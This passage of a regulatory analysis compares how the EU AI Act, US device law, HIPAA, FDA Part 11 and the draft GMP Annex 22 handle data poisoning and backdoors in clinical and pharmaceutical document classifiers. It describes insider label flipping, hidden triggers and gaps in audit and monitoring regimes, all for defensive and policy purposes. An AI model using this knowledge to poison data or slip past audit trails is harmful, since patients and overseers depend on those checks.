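The third use is sorting adverse-event reports at a drug company. In the EU, the company must report serious suspected reactions within 15 days and non-serious ones within 90, so a misclassified serious report can miss its legal deadline. These rules govern the report, not the model, and the classifier is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. Guidance on AI in this field is being prepared, with a public consultation planned for the second quarter of 2027, according to minutes of a June meeting (European Medicines Agency [EMA], 2026). If the company used the same model to sort complaints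 about damaged tablets, the rules for drug manufacturing would apply instead.

### The EU AI Act and altered data

The AI Act is the only binding text discussed here that names data poisoning. Article 15, as quoted in Lewis Silkin's *AI contracts*, requires high-risk systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Technical measures must address data poisoning, model poisoning and evasion "where appropriate". The Act uses "model poisoning" to mean tampering with pretrained components, which would cover a backdoor in a downloaded language model. A non-binding summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page adds that solutions should suit the system's risks and context.

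The phrase "unauthorised third parties" does not describe insiders well. Most of the attackers in Abtahi's scenarios add or change data as part of their job, and a coder with a valid account is arguably neither unauthorised nor a third party. But the Act lists attacks regardless of who carries them out, so a supplier would be unwise to plan only for outsiders.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that unwanted changes in a model's output can have adversarial or non-adversarial causes. The Act covers errors and faults under robustness, and attacks under cybersecurity. Since a single false label looks the same whether it came from an error or an attack, a company needs records that help with both.

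Article 10 sets quality criteria for training, validation and test data, including that the data be error-free and complete "to the best extent possible". The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es, leaves out that qualifier and summarises the criteria as requiring "error-free and complete" data. No hospital archive could meet this stricter version, given that two experts in the radiology study chose different codes for more than a quarter of notes.

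Companies must also document where the data came from and how people labelled it. A general description can meet this requirement without a history of each label. In the earlier example of a fall in recall, such a description would explain how coders correct labels, but it would not show that account C relabelled 150 urgent notes as "routine" in one evening.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically while they operate. These logs can help staff find patients whose documents a poisoned model misclassified, but they do not record who changed the training labels. They need only be kept for six months, and Abtahi estimates that most of his hypothetical attacks would go unnoticed for longer.

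Companies must keep monitoring their systems after release, under a written plan. The European Union has given the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans. Companies must also report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and violations of fundamental rights. Poisoned data that a hospital finds before it harms anyone would not normally count as a serious incident. For medical devices, companies report harm to health under device law instead.

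### Later dates and older systems

The duties in Articles 10, 12 and 15 did not yet apply in December 2026. The Omnibus moved the start date for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. An emergency triage system that is also a medical device falls into both groups, so its supplier should plan for the earlier date.

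Even then, many existing classifiers may stay outside the rules. The European Union applies them to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. The provision does not define a significant change, so it is unclear whether routine retraining counts. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private clinic could therefore keep using a triage classifier from 2026, even a poisoned one, without ever having to meet Article 15. Medical device law would still apply if the classifier is a medical device.

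Companies that build a high-risk system from someone else's model or tools must agree in writing with the supplier on the information and technical access they will receive. The Omnibus adds fines for breaking this rule. Free open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models. A hospital that downloads a free classifier with a hidden backdoor may therefore have no supplier to ask for the training records.

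The Omnibus also allows some systems to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on digital products. The manufacturer must still show the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, so stand-alone triage software can use this option only if it is not a medical device.

AI in medical devices can still be high-risk, but the Commission may limit specific duties where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists forthcoming guidelines on how the Act's requirements, including those on risk and quality management, fit with product law. The Omnibus sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for these guidelines.

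### US device law and the HIPAA Security Rule

US law requires makers of internet-connected medical devices to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after release. They must also list the device's software components, but neither requirement refers to training data.

FDA guidance goes further, but even final guidance does not legally bind manufacturers. The FDA's guidance on device cybersecurity recommends threat modelling and penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the system. A January 2025 draft on AI-enabled device software lists data poisoning among the threats to consider and recommends that manufacturers describe how they collected and labelled their data.

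Abtahi argues that the FDA's approach focuses on performance drift rather than resistance to attack. Drift monitoring can reveal label flipping but would probably miss a backdoor. Predetermined change control plans are optional, although Abtahi describes them as a requirement. A manufacturer can use one to get advance approval for certain changes, including retraining, as long as it follows the agreed procedure.

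The US duty to report incidents is broader than the AI Act's in one respect. Device manufacturers must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it recurred, even if nobody was hurt the first time. If a triage device marked a heart patient's letter as routine, the misclassification could meet this test even if a nurse caught it. The manufacturer would first have to recognise it as a malfunction rather than an ordinary classifier error.

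The HIPAA Security Rule covers all three uses when a hospital or its contractor handles identifiable electronic health information. It does not cover a drug company acting on its own behalf. The rule requires safeguards against improper alteration and destruction of the information, mechanisms that record activity in the systems holding it, and regular reviews of that activity. These requirements apply to notes and codes whether or not anyone later trains a model on them.

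The rule's integrity and audit provisions stop applying to the training copy once the hospital has properly de-identified it. If a contractor's employee then changes 150 labels in that copy, the classifier is damaged as much as it would be if the records were still identifiable. The hospital would have to require an audit log in its contract with the contractor.

Reporting requirements are also incomplete. A contractor must tell the hospital about security incidents, including unauthorised modification of protected information. The separate duty to notify patients and the government covers improper acquisition, access, use or disclosure, so it may not apply when a coder who was allowed to open the records enters false labels.

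In January 2025, the health department proposed a stricter Security Rule that, if adopted, would require penetration tests at least once a year. Such tests could show whether an outsider can reach the archive, but not whether the labels in it are correct.

### Electronic records in drug companies

The FDA's rule on electronic records, Part 11, is binding and applies to records that other FDA rules require. Companies must validate the systems that hold these records, including the systems' ability to detect invalid or altered records. They must also keep secure, time-stamped audit trails that preserve earlier entries. If someone changes a required adverse-event record from "serious" to "non-serious", the old value should remain visible.

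A label changed in an exported training file may leave no trace. Part 11 does not mention machine learning, and a company may not regard a training copy as a required record. The company could catch such changes by training only on an export whose labels it has checked against the audited database.

EU drug factories follow Annex 11, a guideline on computerised systems. Inspectors use it when judging whether a factory meets its binding duty to follow good manufacturing practice. It recommends evaluating systems periodically and considering, based on risk, an audit trail for relevant changes and deletions. European Pharmaceutical Review notes that Annex 11 was last substantively updated in 2011 and was not written with machine learning in mind.

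A new Annex 22 would deal with AI directly. The European Commission opened a consultation on it and a revised Annex 11 in July 2025, according to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*. The consultation draft, *Annex 22* from PIC/S, the inspection scheme that helped develop the text, covers AI models in manufacturing that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

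The draft has detailed rules for test data. Experts should verify the labels through a process that ensures very high accuracy, and the test should cover relevant subgroups. Developers should have no access to the test data, and an audit trail should record every access and change. The draft has no matching rule for training data.

These rules would still expose some kinds of training data poisoning. Suppose 40 of a factory's 500 urgent complaints concern one product, and an attacker relabels 24 of them as routine before the company sets aside 20% of its data for testing. About eight of the 40 complaints end up in the test set, where experts correct the false labels. If the company treats the product as a subgroup, it will see that the model misses all eight. If it checks only overall recall, the same errors lower that figure by at most eight points, and the company may not investigate.

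The draft also requires a review of the features that led to each classification. Reviewers might question an ordinary trigger such as "fever", but not a nonsense word that is absent from the test data.

### Annex 22 is still a draft

Annex 22 received about 1,300 public comments, according to EMA's notes on a February meeting (EMA, 2026). The agency then scheduled an expert workshop for 30 June and 1 July (EMA, *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop*). EMA's June minutes list publication for early 2027, so companies should not treat the 2025 text as a current requirement.

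The draft advises against using generative AI, including large language models, in critical manufacturing applications, but this may change. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that EMA is reassessing this position after comments in support of such models. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, also doubts that the ban will survive. He points out that language models fit poorly with the draft's rule on independent test data, because users do not know what text the models were trained on. For the same reason, it is hard to rule out poisoned data in that text.

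This ban does not apply to a BERT-type classifier that always gives the same output for the same input. This consistency makes the classifier easier to validate but does not protect it from poisoning.

### What a frozen model leaves open

Draft Annex 22 applies only to static models, which do not incorporate new data during use. It advises against using continuously learning models in critical applications. Under such a rule, a reviewer who enters 60 false corrections a month cannot change the running model. The corrections take effect only if the company trains a new version on them, and change control then gives someone a chance to examine the labels before deployment.

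PIC/S also asks companies to detect unauthorised changes to a tested model, which they can do by checking its signature.

Freezing a model does nothing about poison that was already in the training data. If the archive contained 100 notes with a hidden trigger, the company validates the model with the backdoor in it, and configuration control then keeps the backdoor in place. A freeze can also help the backdoor last, because further training on clean data might have weakened it.

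Reference stores are a harder case because editing an entry leaves the model's weights unchanged. The draft's scope excludes models that adapt "by incorporating new data", which seems to exclude a model whose store keeps growing. However, its glossary defines a static model as one whose parameters are final, and entries in a store are not parameters. A company could therefore claim that its model is static while people keep editing the examples it relies on.

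Change control could close this gap, since it covers the whole system as well as the model. The company would have to treat each change to the store as a change to the system, record it and decide whether to repeat the tests. If the company treats new entries as routine content, an attacker can alter the classifier's output without triggering any of these steps.

The AI Act has a similar gap. It defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, so Article 10's quality criteria do not clearly cover a reference store. Article 15 fits better because it requires general resilience to attacks and covers inputs designed to cause mistakes. Neither article mentions reference stores.

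Some regulators allow a classifier to change after deployment. The FDA's optional change plans permit retraining agreed in advance, and the AI Act lets a supplier describe future changes in its first assessment so that they do not require a new one. Both arrangements make it easier to repair an outdated classifier, but they also let an attacker keep poisoning it through retraining data, so checks on incoming labels matter more than they do for a static model.

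### Is attack testing rarely mandatory?

Abtahi claims that regulators rarely mandate adversarial robustness testing. The table compares the rules on such testing and on three related duties. It also includes NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, which is voluntary but gives regulators and buyers a common vocabulary.

| Regime | Force | Attack testing | Data records | Monitoring after release | Incident reports |
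|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | No specific test, but measures against poisoning where appropriate | Data origin, labelling methods and event logs | Required | Serious incidents |
| US device law and FDA guidance | Law binding, guidance not | Recommended | Description of training data recommended | Plan for security flaws required | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions |
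| HIPAA Security Rule | Binding | Not required | Activity in systems with identifiable health data | Regular review of that activity | From contractor to hospital |
| FDA Part 11 | Binding | Not required | Audit trail for required records | Not specified | Not specified |
| EU Annex 11 | Guideline | Not specified | Audit trail, depending on risk | Periodic evaluation | Internal |
| EU Annex 22 | Draft guideline | Not specified | Detailed for test data only | Recommended | Not specified |
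| NIST taxonomy | Voluntary | Describes attacks and defences | No duty | No duty | No duty |

The claim is correct if "mandate" means a legal duty to attack the classifier or poison a copy of its training data, because none of these texts imposes that duty for document classifiers. The AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing for general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models, but not for high-risk systems.

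Article 15 of the AI Act requires suppliers to address data poisoning where appropriate. Abtahi groups the Act with rules that have no specific requirements, which is misleading if readers take it to mean that the Act ignores poisoning. Suppliers may find it hard to show that their measures work without testing them, so the Act could lead to attack tests in practice. That will depend on technical standards and on how strictly assessors interpret "where appropriate".

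He proposes that regulators require poisoning tests before a medical AI product goes on sale. He also sees an opportunity in the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for sharing health data, because the Commission must adopt detailed measures for it by March 2027. These could include adversarial testing and security certification for suppliers.

The supplier could test a document classifier by adding 50, 250 and 1,000 poisoned notes in turn to a copy of the training archive, running its usual filters, training the model and measuring the attack success rate. It should also report how many clean notes the filters removed and how recall changed in rare classes. This would show how well the supplier's defences work against known attacks, but not whether the original archive was clean, so the supplier would still need the provenance records.
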